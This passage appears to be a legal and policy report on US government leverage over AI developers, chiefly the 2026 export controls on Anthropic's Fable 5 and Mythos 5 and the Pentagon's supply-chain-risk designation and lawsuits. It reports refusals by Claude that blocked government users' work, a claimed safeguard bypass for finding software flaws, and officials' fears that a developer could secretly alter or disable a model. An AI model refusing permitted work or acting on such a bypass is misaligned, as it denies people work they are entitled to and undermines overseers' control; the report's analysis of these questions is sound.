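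Apple's case is of limited help to a developer. Apple argued largely that no statute covered the demand, but the Defense Production Act expressly lets the president make companies accept orders. Apple also had no part in the crime, while a defence vendor has chosen to sell to the military. Apple's speech argument applies much better to a developer, but no appeals court ruled on it.

A company that keeps refusing a government demand after a court has ruled against it can face escalating fines. A 2007 surveillance law let the government demand the communications of foreign targets without individual warrants. Yahoo refused and lost before the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 2008. The government then asked the court to fine the company at least $250,000 a day, with the amount doubling every week. Four weeks of resistance would have cost more than $26 million. Yahoo complied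 while it appealed, and lost the appeal that August. The public learned of the threatened fine only in 2014.

That demand was for information Yahoo already held, under a law written for such demands, so it is much more like an order for more capacity than an order to retrain. The secrecy is relevant in all three cases, because a dispute over a classified use of a model could also stay out of public view, leaving the developer to fight without help from customers, other companies or the press.

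If the Defense Production Act does not authorise a particular order, the president would need another source of power, which the Supreme Court's 1952 decision in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* makes difficult to establish. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Court ruled against him six to three because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. In a separate opinion that has since become the most influential, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has approved an action and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants.

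A priority order within the terms of the Act falls in the strongest category, so the steel case gives a developer no defence to an order for more capacity. The case does matter if the government tries to take the weights. In 1952 the Act still had a title that let the president requisition property, though the government told the court that the procedure was too slow. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let that title expire in 1953. A president who seized a model today would therefore have less support from the Act than Truman could have had.

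A 1948 conscription law still lets the president place compulsory orders for the armed forces and take over a "plant, mine, or other facility" whose owner refuses. Congress had factories in mind, but government lawyers could argue that a data centre is a facility and a model is an article it produces. It is hard to predict how a court would rule.

### The June 2026 export controls

The US government's most forceful intervention against a frontier model so far made a developer stop supplying it. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about its two most advanced models. Fable 5 was available to the public, while Mythos 5, which had stronger cybersecurity abilities, went to a smaller group. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

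Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) refers to a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

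The letter's stated concern was use by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia, according to a Reuters report relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites public reporting that an unnamed US company prompted the letter by telling senior officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards. An attacker who did the same might use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

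Anthropic disputed how serious this was. By its account, the letter gave no details, and officials had described the bypass only orally. The technique mainly involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration that turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It said that outside testers, the US government and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a bypass that worked broadly.

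Outsiders cannot tell who was right about the particular technique, because Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down and the government did not publish its evidence. Officials did have grounds for general concern. Anthropic conceded that someone would probably find a broad bypass eventually, and Mayer Brown considers that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the intelligence worry a factual basis. A government should act before the first successful attack. But Anthropic made a fair point when it wrote that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

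The legal theory was new in several ways. Commerce regularly tells companies by private letter that they need a licence for certain exports, usually to specific customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) gives the example of chips bound for particular Chinese buyers. This letter covered every foreigner in the world. Commerce relied on a power over emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on a rule about military intelligence users in listed countries.

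Commerce also treated using a model over the internet as an export. In three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had told companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce authority over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. These objections look substantial, but the order ended within weeks.

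On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic could then resume supplying the model to a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Four days later, Commerce withdrew the requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter as saying a licence was "no longer required". Access returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

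The US government lifted the export controls after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, noted that Fable 5 now handed some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to an older model, Opus 4.8. If this was a condition of lifting the controls, the government had obtained a change to a commercial model in 18 days without relying on the Defense Production Act. But the change made the product more cautious, and Anthropic might have made it anyway once it knew of the bypass.

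Officials may have singled out Anthropic because of its quarrel with the Pentagon. The order came less than four months after the president had told agencies to stop using the company's products, it named only Anthropic's models, and its breadth was unprecedented. It also conflicted with the administration's policy, since Commerce had announced in 2025 that it would rescind the previous government's AI export rule on the grounds that it stifled innovation. Just Security reports that some people suspected a link but offers no evidence of one. It called on Commerce to explain itself.

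Other facts are evidence against retaliation. Another company reportedly raised the warning, and the department that made the decision was not a party to the contract dispute. The letters, as lawyers and reporters describe them, concern cyber risk and contain no demand that Anthropic accept "any lawful use". An official who wanted to punish the company would also have had little reason to allow the models back online in under three weeks, while the Pentagon dispute was still in court. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce", which describes the mood but is not evidence of motive.

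The government's treatment of another developer also weakens the suspicion. On 26 June that company, which Mayer Brown does not name, announced that it had shown its next models to the government and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of approved partners. Officials were evidently worried about more than one company's models, although they sent this developer a request and the other a binding order.

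On the public evidence, a link to the Pentagon dispute is possible but unproven. The cyber explanation adequately accounts for the decision to act, but accounts less well for the decision to cover every foreigner at once, which haste could also explain. This assessment would change if internal messages were found that mentioned the dispute, or if there were proof that Commerce knew of equally serious bypasses in rival models and took no action.

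Whatever the motive, other developers now know that Commerce can take a leading product off the market within hours. That knowledge could help a defence official get better contract terms from them, even if the official never mentioned it.

### Pressure without an order

Governments can also pressure a vendor through decisions they already have to make about it. For a defence supplier, the most direct example is security clearances, which an agency could delay or review without giving much of a reason. Since *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 case about a worker at a Navy submarine base, courts have rarely second-guessed the judgement behind a clearance decision. That deference makes sense for protecting secrets, but it also makes it easier for an agency to retaliate against a vendor and hide its motive.

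An investigation can hurt a company even if it finds nothing, because lawyers cost money and customers get nervous. Courts sometimes intervene, as in August 2025, when a federal judge blocked a Federal Trade Commission demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. The commission has also made large document demands of AI companies, including one in 2024 about their partnerships with cloud providers. Nothing suggests that this inquiry was connected to defence contracts. Regulators have many legitimate reasons to investigate a new industry that handles personal data and takes billions from its own suppliers, so it is hard to identify an investigation with an improper motive.

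Investment and merger reviews can give a government leverage over frontier developers, which need large amounts of capital and in several cases have raised some of it from Gulf states. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can recommend that the president block a foreign stake on security grounds, and a long review can end a deal even without a formal refusal. The committee's powers come from permanent provisions of the Defense Production Act.

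Chip licences work in a similar way. Developers need them to put advanced chips in data centres in some countries, and chipmakers need them to sell to China. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. The licensing law exists to protect national security, and a payment does not make a chip safer to export, although the deal can be called a bargain because the firms got something valuable in return.

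Officials can also attack a company in public. On 7 August 2025, President Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over past business ties to China. Tan visited the White House four days later, and on 22 August the government announced it would take a stake of about 10 percent in Intel, paid for largely with grants it had already promised the company. Intel was short of money and had its own reasons to agree, so the attack may not have caused the deal, but it is unlikely to have strengthened Intel's position in the talks.

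Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" in the post that announced the February ban. Elected officials are entitled to criticise a supplier, and a vendor can still refuse a government's demands if it faces only insults. Criticism puts more pressure on a vendor when the speaker controls licences, clearances and contracts, because customers and investors may start to plan for further government action.

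A private request can be harder to contest than any of these. The developer that staged its release in June described the arrangement as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a regular process for future models. It may have been glad to cooperate, but it had also just seen Anthropic lose two products overnight. Because it complied voluntarily, a court had no order to review.

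At least one court has given legal weight to informal government pressure. During the Vietnam War, officials pressed aircraft makers to put military work first, often without issuing formal priority orders, and McDonnell Douglas delivered airliners late to Eastern Air Lines. Eastern sued and won a large verdict, but in 1976 a federal appeals court overturned it and held that the Defense Production Act could protect a manufacturer that had complied with such requests. The ruling helps a developer facing customer claims because it complied, but not one that wants to refuse.

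## What happened between Anthropic and the Pentagon?

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon made "all lawful uses" a condition for putting Claude on GenAI.mil, but Anthropic kept its limits on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. From 4 December to 4 March, Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language on those two points. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the private talks as "staid and respectful" in its August 2026 order, which is the fullest public record of the dispute.

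Both sides were blunter in public. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hegseth issued his memorandum on "any lawful use". Reporters also quoted Hegseth saying the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars", a reference to the talks with Anthropic.

By mid-February, officials were talking openly about ending the relationship. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quotes a senior administration official whose main complaint was that it was unclear which uses the two restrictions covered. The Pentagon did not want to negotiate each use with a vendor or have Claude block one unexpectedly. The official claimed that one of the other three developers had already accepted the Pentagon's terms and that the remaining two were more flexible than Anthropic.

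A day later, an anonymous source told Axios that top defence officials had long been annoyed with the company and were glad of a chance "to pick a public fight" (Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026)). If this single account is right, some officials wanted the confrontation before the talks had failed.

### The question about Venezuela

In early January US forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. The military used Claude in the operation through Palantir's software. The official who spoke to Axios said that an Anthropic executive later asked a Palantir executive whether Claude had been used, in a way that implied disapproval because people had been shot. Anthropic denied this, saying it had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon, or with industry partners outside "routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

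That exception could cover a conversation with Palantir. Ma (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* that by March Anthropic was describing the inquiry as routine, while Palantir and the Pentagon saw it as a possible threat to their access. The two sides therefore seem to agree that someone at Anthropic asked a question, but to disagree about what it meant.

Michael said on a podcast that the query made him wonder what would happen if "some refusal happened for the next fight like this one". He raised the concern with Hegseth, and the Pentagon's leaders realised how heavily they depended on a single supplier. The concern was reasonable whatever the executive had meant, because the military had no other frontier model on its classified networks.

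The evidence that Anthropic tried to interfere is much weaker. In a court declaration, Michael described an unnamed Anthropic executive's comment to a software vendor about an operation, almost certainly the same episode. The California court found nothing in the government's record to show whether the executive objected on moral or legal grounds or doubted Claude's abilities. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop Claude's use in the operation. Before the government took any action, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

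The company could not see how the military used Claude, so asking Palantir was one of the few ways to find out whether users were following Anthropic's policy. A defence ministry might still dislike a supplier asking questions about a secret raid.

### The ultimatum and the refusal

On 24 February Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth. Heck later told the court that Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable" and did not suggest that its models were unsafe or insecure. The government did not dispute her account.

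He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from other agencies and from anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He added that the company had never objected to particular military operations or tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner".

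### The posts of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump wrote on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, would have six months to phase it out. He said that if the company was not helpful during that period, he would use his powers to make it comply, with "major civil and criminal consequences".

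Hegseth posted on X a little over an hour later, accusing Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk, and barred every contractor, supplier and partner of the military from doing any business with it. He also wrote that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months to allow a "seamless transition".

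So the armed forces could keep using Claude in a war, even though a defence contractor could not use it even in its accounts department. The attack on Iran began the next day, and Claude was still in use a week later. The long phase-out period makes it harder to believe that officials feared imminent sabotage, although a customer that cannot switch overnight does need some time to do so.

Other agencies, which had not been involved in the argument over the Pentagon's contract terms, began acting on the posts within hours. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude that day. A State Department message told staff "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP and strip them out as a sub[contractor]". The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access the following week, and the National Nuclear Security Administration sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

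OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Michael had already approached the company after the Venezuela episode, which makes the speed less surprising. He said he wanted several suppliers on "all the same exact terms" because he needed redundancy.

The deal caused anger at both companies. In a memo to his staff that day, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon "safety theater". On 7 March Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, announced her resignation. She wrote that surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomy "deserved more deliberation than they got".

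### Designated, and "very close" to a deal

The Pentagon wrote its justification after Hegseth had announced the designation. Michael's four-page memorandum is dated 2 March, and the government's record contains no earlier mention of Anthropic as a possible supply chain risk. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March under Section 3252 and Section 4713, the latter of which the Yale Journal on Regulation calls "rarely used". The heading of the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) in the Section 4713 case gives the same date. Anthropic received Hegseth's letter on 4 March. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days and told officials to write the ban into current and future contracts.

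In his memorandum, Michael described a risk that had grown in stages, first when Anthropic insisted on limits beyond the law, then when it asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain", then when it took its case to the press, and again when its leaders questioned a use of Claude during active operations.

The claim about an approval role comes from Michael's account of the 4 December meeting, where Anthropic offered to grant exceptions by telephone. In March the Pentagon publicly said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command", as Fortune (2026) reported. Amodei replied that the two limits concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". Michael was referring to a real offer, but the California court found no wider demand. The term "approval role" makes the offer sound much broader than a procedure for waiving two restrictions.

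Michael also wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during a war. On the podcast he worried that a rogue developer might "poison the model", for instance by training it to hallucinate on purpose. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company could not access a model once it was deployed.

Government lawyers later put more weight on another danger, that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter" a model before delivering it. Any developer could do that, so the government still had to explain why it trusted Anthropic less than other developers.

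The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and that these refusals had more than once blocked work that government users wanted, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came from the commercial model, not Claude Gov. But a commander has reason to fear an unexpected refusal even if nobody intended harm.

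Michael emailed Amodei on the morning of 4 March, the day after the designation. He thanked Amodei for sending a draft quickly and wrote, "I think we are very close here". He apparently attached new contract language, and said he was running out of time.

The government argued in court that it would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish the company for its public statements. The judge thought the email was hard to reconcile with Michael's description of Anthropic, two days earlier, as a hostile company and an "unacceptable" risk. Alternatively, the Pentagon may have been using the designation as leverage and would have dropped it once Anthropic signed. That would fit Hegseth's February ultimatum, which made the designation depend on whether the company accepted his terms. It fits less well with the government lawyers' later claim that Anthropic could tamper with its models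 whatever the contract said.

It is not clear why the deal fell through. The Information published an internal memo by Amodei on 4 March, according to the government. In the memo, Amodei called much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying "just straight up lies" and wrote that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump. The leak is unlikely to have helped, but Amodei still described recent talks with the Pentagon as "productive conversations" after the designation.

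### The government keeps talking to Anthropic about Mythos

On 7 April, about a month after the designation, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme for using its Mythos model in defensive cybersecurity. It gave government partners access and offered national security customers free resources for securing critical software. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed possible collaboration. News reports around that time said the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

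NASA had ended at least some of its access to Anthropic's services weeks earlier. The National Security Agency is a more awkward case for the government because it is part of the Pentagon, where the Section 4713 designation was still in force. The government gave the California court no evidence explaining why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

One defence of these projects is that engineers can check any software flaw a model reports before they act on it, so an error or a hidden fault is less dangerous than it would be during a strike. The chief information officer could also grant exemptions from the ban, though whether the National Security Agency had one is not public. But if officials could manage the risk case by case, it is harder to accept Hegseth's formal finding that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available.

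The administration still had no single position by September. That month, Michael reaffirmed the designation after comments by Commerce Secretary Lutnick. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic.

### Replacing Claude

Officials knew in advance that replacing Claude would be difficult. The senior official who threatened in February to cut Anthropic off conceded that rival models were "just behind" in specialised government uses. Michael acknowledged that Claude had become "deeply embedded", and said other developers had been less aggressive about sending engineers to work with customers. An agreement for classified use of Grok was already in place, but sources doubted that it was a like-for-like substitute, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s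 Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*.

The way the military had installed Claude probably made it easier to replace. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude sat "on top" of existing software, worked more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent, and had no connection to weapons. Engineers could therefore replace it with another model without rebuilding the weapons systems.

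Some units dropped Claude quickly. On 20 March a Marine Corps colonel told Janes that the service would not use it in Maven. Palantir needed longer, and its chief executive, Alex Karp, said on 12 March that its products were still integrated with Anthropic and would probably work with other models in future (Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026)).

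Staff described the early weeks as wasteful. In a March news report carried by WDEZ, one official said people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". Some had gone back to using tools such as Excel to answer questions about large datasets that they used to ask Claude. Developers were frustrated at losing Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which was widely used at the Pentagon. Another senior official acknowledged their frustration but thought they should not rely on a single tool.

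Vincent reports that by 10 September Michael was saying that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and that the remaining tenth of the classified work would follow by the end of the month. On 11 October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told CBS that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no operational impact. Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* that users could now choose among models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

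Michael went further and said that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok "way faster" than both. Even if they did, the comparison was probably unfair to Claude, because the Pentagon was replacing Anthropic's models and had little reason to install newer ones. Users were presumably comparing recent rivals with an old version of Claude.

Michael and Sankar also had reasons to call the change a success. Michael was a leading figure in the break with Anthropic, and Sankar says that the freedom to switch models is driving Palantir's commercial growth. Neither gave measurements. The complaints come mostly from anonymous officials in the first month, before the alternatives were fully in place. Most likely, the change was costly for a few months, and then the replacement was adequate. No total cost has become public.

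### The lawsuits so far

Anthropic went to court in California over the Section 3252 designation and the two posts, and in the D.C. Circuit over the Section 4713 designation. The main dates come from the courts' orders, news reports and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case*, an online file on the D.C. litigation.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California |
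| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks the two posts and the Section 3252 designation |
| 2 April | The government appeals; both sides later ask to pause that appeal |
| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit declines to suspend the Section 4713 designation but speeds up the case |
| 19 May | The D.C. Circuit hears argument |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit upholds the Section 4713 designation, 2–1 |
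| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

None of these rulings required the Pentagon to keep using Claude. In her March order, Lin expressly left the Pentagon free to switch vendors by lawful means. The Section 4713 designation also remained in force throughout, which is why Michael could write on 3 September, a week after losing in California, that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the Pentagon and its contractors (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026)).

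After the August ruling, Anthropic said it wanted to work "productively with the government", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. Its latest known step was to request a rehearing in October, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. By early December, neither side had announced a settlement or a new contract.

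## When does refusing to buy become unlawful punishment?

Two courts have ruled on the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, and they disagree about what happened. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California found that officials had punished the company for criticising them. In September, two of three appeals judges in Washington found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. The courts applied different statutes, which explains part of the disagreement, but both also had to apply the same Constitution.

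### What the Constitution protects

Keen Umbehr collected rubbish for Wabaunsee County, Kansas, and criticised its commissioners at public meetings and in local newspapers. After they voted to end his contract, he sued. In *Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing existing government work in retaliation for what they say. The Court left open whether a company seeking its first contract has the same protection, so a developer that already sells to the government has a safer claim than one that doesn't.

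To win, a contractor must show that the First Amendment protects what it said, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still escape liability by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. For example, the commissioners could have dropped Umbehr for missing collections if they would also have dropped a contractor with the same record who had not spoken out.

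Contractors have weaker speech protection than ordinary citizens, because a buyer needs some control over the people who do its work. Courts weigh the speech against the government's interest in getting the job done, under a test from *Pickering* (1968), in which a teacher was fired over a letter to a newspaper. The speech must also concern a public matter, so a private complaint about late payment would not qualify. The weaker protection applies only while officials act as buyers, and courts apply the stricter rule if officials use powers that no ordinary customer has.

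In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group claimed that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had pressed insurers and banks to stop doing business with it because of its views. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case go ahead, holding that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. Officials may still criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it.

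Under the Fifth Amendment, the government generally owes a company notice and a chance to respond if it damages the company's name and also takes away a legal right, such as the right to compete for contracts. Lawyers call this test "stigma-plus". An official insult alone is not enough for a lawsuit. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), a police chief posted notices in liquor shops naming a woman as an excessive drinker, which made it illegal to sell her alcohol. The Supreme Court held that she should have had a chance to object first.

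The government can act first and hear objections later in a real emergency, such as when a suspected terrorist group might move its money. The D.C. Circuit applied this rule on 18 August 2026 to Hesai Technology, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had not shown any urgency, so it should have let Hesai see and answer the unclassified evidence before the listing.

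### Two early orders

Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued, restoring the position before 27 February while the case continued. She said the government's measures would, for example, have barred the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website, and barred a company whose customer service chatbot ran on Claude from being a defence contractor. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and it complied with the injunction for the next five months.

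On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it considered Anthropic's other case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the news site MeriTalk. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) identifies the judges as Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, the same three who decided the case in September. Henderson later sided with Anthropic, so the April order did not reliably indicate each judge's final vote.

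### Lin's ruling on Section 3252

On 27 August Lin granted summary judgment, deciding the case without a trial because she saw no genuine dispute about the facts that mattered. Anthropic won on retaliation, due process and the limits of Section 3252.

The government argued that the case involved only contract negotiations, not protected speech. Lin disagreed, because the company had been discussing the proper limits on government use of AI, a matter of public concern. She treated both its public statements and its private explanations to the Pentagon as protected speech.

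Lin relied partly on Hegseth's post as evidence of motive, since it attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "Silicon Valley ideology". He had also announced the punishment on social media before the Pentagon made the legally required findings. Lin thought that made little sense unless the aim was to make an example of the company.

The angry post may only show how an official talks. Michael's memorandum is better evidence because it was the Pentagon's formal justification for the designation. In it, the undersecretary gave the company's public statements as a reason for the decision, writing that the risk had grown as Anthropic began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

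The government then had to prove that it would have done the same to a company that had stayed silent. Lin found that it had not proved this. The two restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon cleared and praised Anthropic, and nobody there had recorded a supply chain concern until the dispute became public. This argument is good but not conclusive. Hegseth first demanded in January that every vendor drop such terms, so Anthropic's refusal was new even though the restrictions were not.

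Lin's other argument is weaker. Government lawyers had said that Anthropic could secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed, and she took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have saved the company. But Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that accepting them would save it, so the lawyers' statement may show only that the government later changed its explanation.

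Lin held that the *Pickering* test, which gives contractors weaker protection, did not apply, because a government-wide ban and an order to private companies go well beyond ending a contract. The government's lawyer accepted that such actions fall outside the test. Lin added that Anthropic would have won under *Pickering* too, since the government had no evidence that national security required such broad measures.

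At the hearing, Lin asked whether the government could lawfully end a contract solely to stop a company from criticising the president. The government's lawyer would not give a yes or no answer. *Umbehr* had already settled most of that question, though lawyers are generally wary of conceding hypothetical cases.

#### The order to other contractors

In a post, Hegseth ordered defence contractors not to do any business with Anthropic. Lin called the order a secondary boycott, meaning an attempt to hurt a company by making third parties stop dealing with it. The government conceded that no statute authorised the order. It argued that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, so the post had no legal effect and a court had nothing to review.

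Lin rejected that argument, which would let an official avoid review by issuing plainly illegal orders. Hegseth had never withdrawn the order, and law firms had warned clients to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. When Lin asked the government in March to agree to an injunction against the order, its lawyer refused.

She struck down the order because Hegseth had no power to issue it, and cited *Vullo* only on the separate question of whether business dealings can involve protected speech. The ruling therefore leaves open how a court would treat a similar boycott that Congress had authorised.

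#### Why Anthropic did not fit the definition

Lin read Section 3252, which refers to an "adversary" and sabotage, as covering covert acts and hacking, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. The law's history fits her reading. According to Lawfare, Congress passed it after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified Pentagon networks.

The government replied that a company as hostile as Anthropic might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way. Lin found no evidence for that inference. Many suppliers could hide something in an update, and Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and argued in public. She reasoned that if officials could designate any supplier they found too difficult to trust, the statute would hardly limit them.

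The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. Hegseth's six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss the milder measures he was supposed to have considered. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the undersecretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was also negotiating with Anthropic. He said that reorganisations in 2025 had given his office responsibility for AI risks. Even if so, the Pentagon had not changed the rule, and following it would have kept the negotiator from also judging the risk.

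The government argued that these mistakes were harmless error, meaning they did not affect the result. Its lawyers told Lin there was no doubt about Hegseth's "commitment to his course of action", but she thought better information might still have changed his mind. Oddly, under the government's argument, the more firmly an official has decided in advance, the easier it is to excuse skipping the procedure.

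Lin concluded that the official reasons were probably a pretext. Michael finished his memorandum one business day after Hegseth ordered the result. Michael warned in a declaration of 17 March that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he filed another, in which he dropped the warning and discussed only the danger of future updates.

#### Notice, and the claim Anthropic lost

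On due process, Lin found that Anthropic had suffered both harms required by the stigma-plus test. The government had in effect labelled it an adversary and taken away its right to compete for federal work. The government replied that the company's revenue had grown in the spring, but by then her injunction was already limiting the damage.

Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. Lin thought this mattered in practice, because the company could easily have corrected Michael's belief that it could access a deployed model. She saw no emergency that justified designating the company without hearing from it first. The Pentagon decides when to install new models, so it could hold a hearing before any future model posed a danger.

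Anthropic lost its broadest claim, that the president had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. Under Supreme Court precedent, a president who goes beyond a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. Anthropic had mentioned four procurement laws only in passing and had not shown that the president clearly lacked constitutional authority. Lin still barred agencies from carrying out the order, because it was retaliatory and came without a hearing. The ruling therefore leaves open the possibility that a president could order a similar ban for lawful reasons.

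### The D.C. Circuit's ruling on Section 4713

The D.C. Circuit held in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (25 September 2026) that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a risk covered by Section 4713. Judge Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Rao joined it.

Katsas began with how Anthropic builds its models. The company disables some tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons, and trains Claude to follow written principles it calls a constitution. He quoted Amodei on how this training gives the model an identity and values. Katsas treated this approach, a selling point for most customers, as evidence that Anthropic shapes what the model will and will not do. Claude had already refused requests from government users more than once.

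He also relied on a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred using Claude in an overseas operation. In his view, the dispute left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed. Lin had considered what seems to be the same episode and found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to interfere.

The majority did not require the Pentagon to show that the company had a bad motive. In Section 4713, "maliciously" applies to introducing unwanted functions but not to "otherwise manipulate". On this reading, a company can create a supply chain risk by openly designing its product to refuse certain work, even if it means well. At the hearing in May, Katsas said the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called the model "a fundamental black box".

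Both descriptions fit every frontier model, including those the Pentagon bought instead. The majority's best answer is that Anthropic had refused the contract term meant to reduce this uncertainty, while the other vendors had accepted it. That answers only part of the concern, because accepting a term does not remove the refusals trained into a model.

CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. That seems right. An agency head must still find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would do, but judges who defer heavily to those findings will seldom overturn them.

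#### Notice after the event

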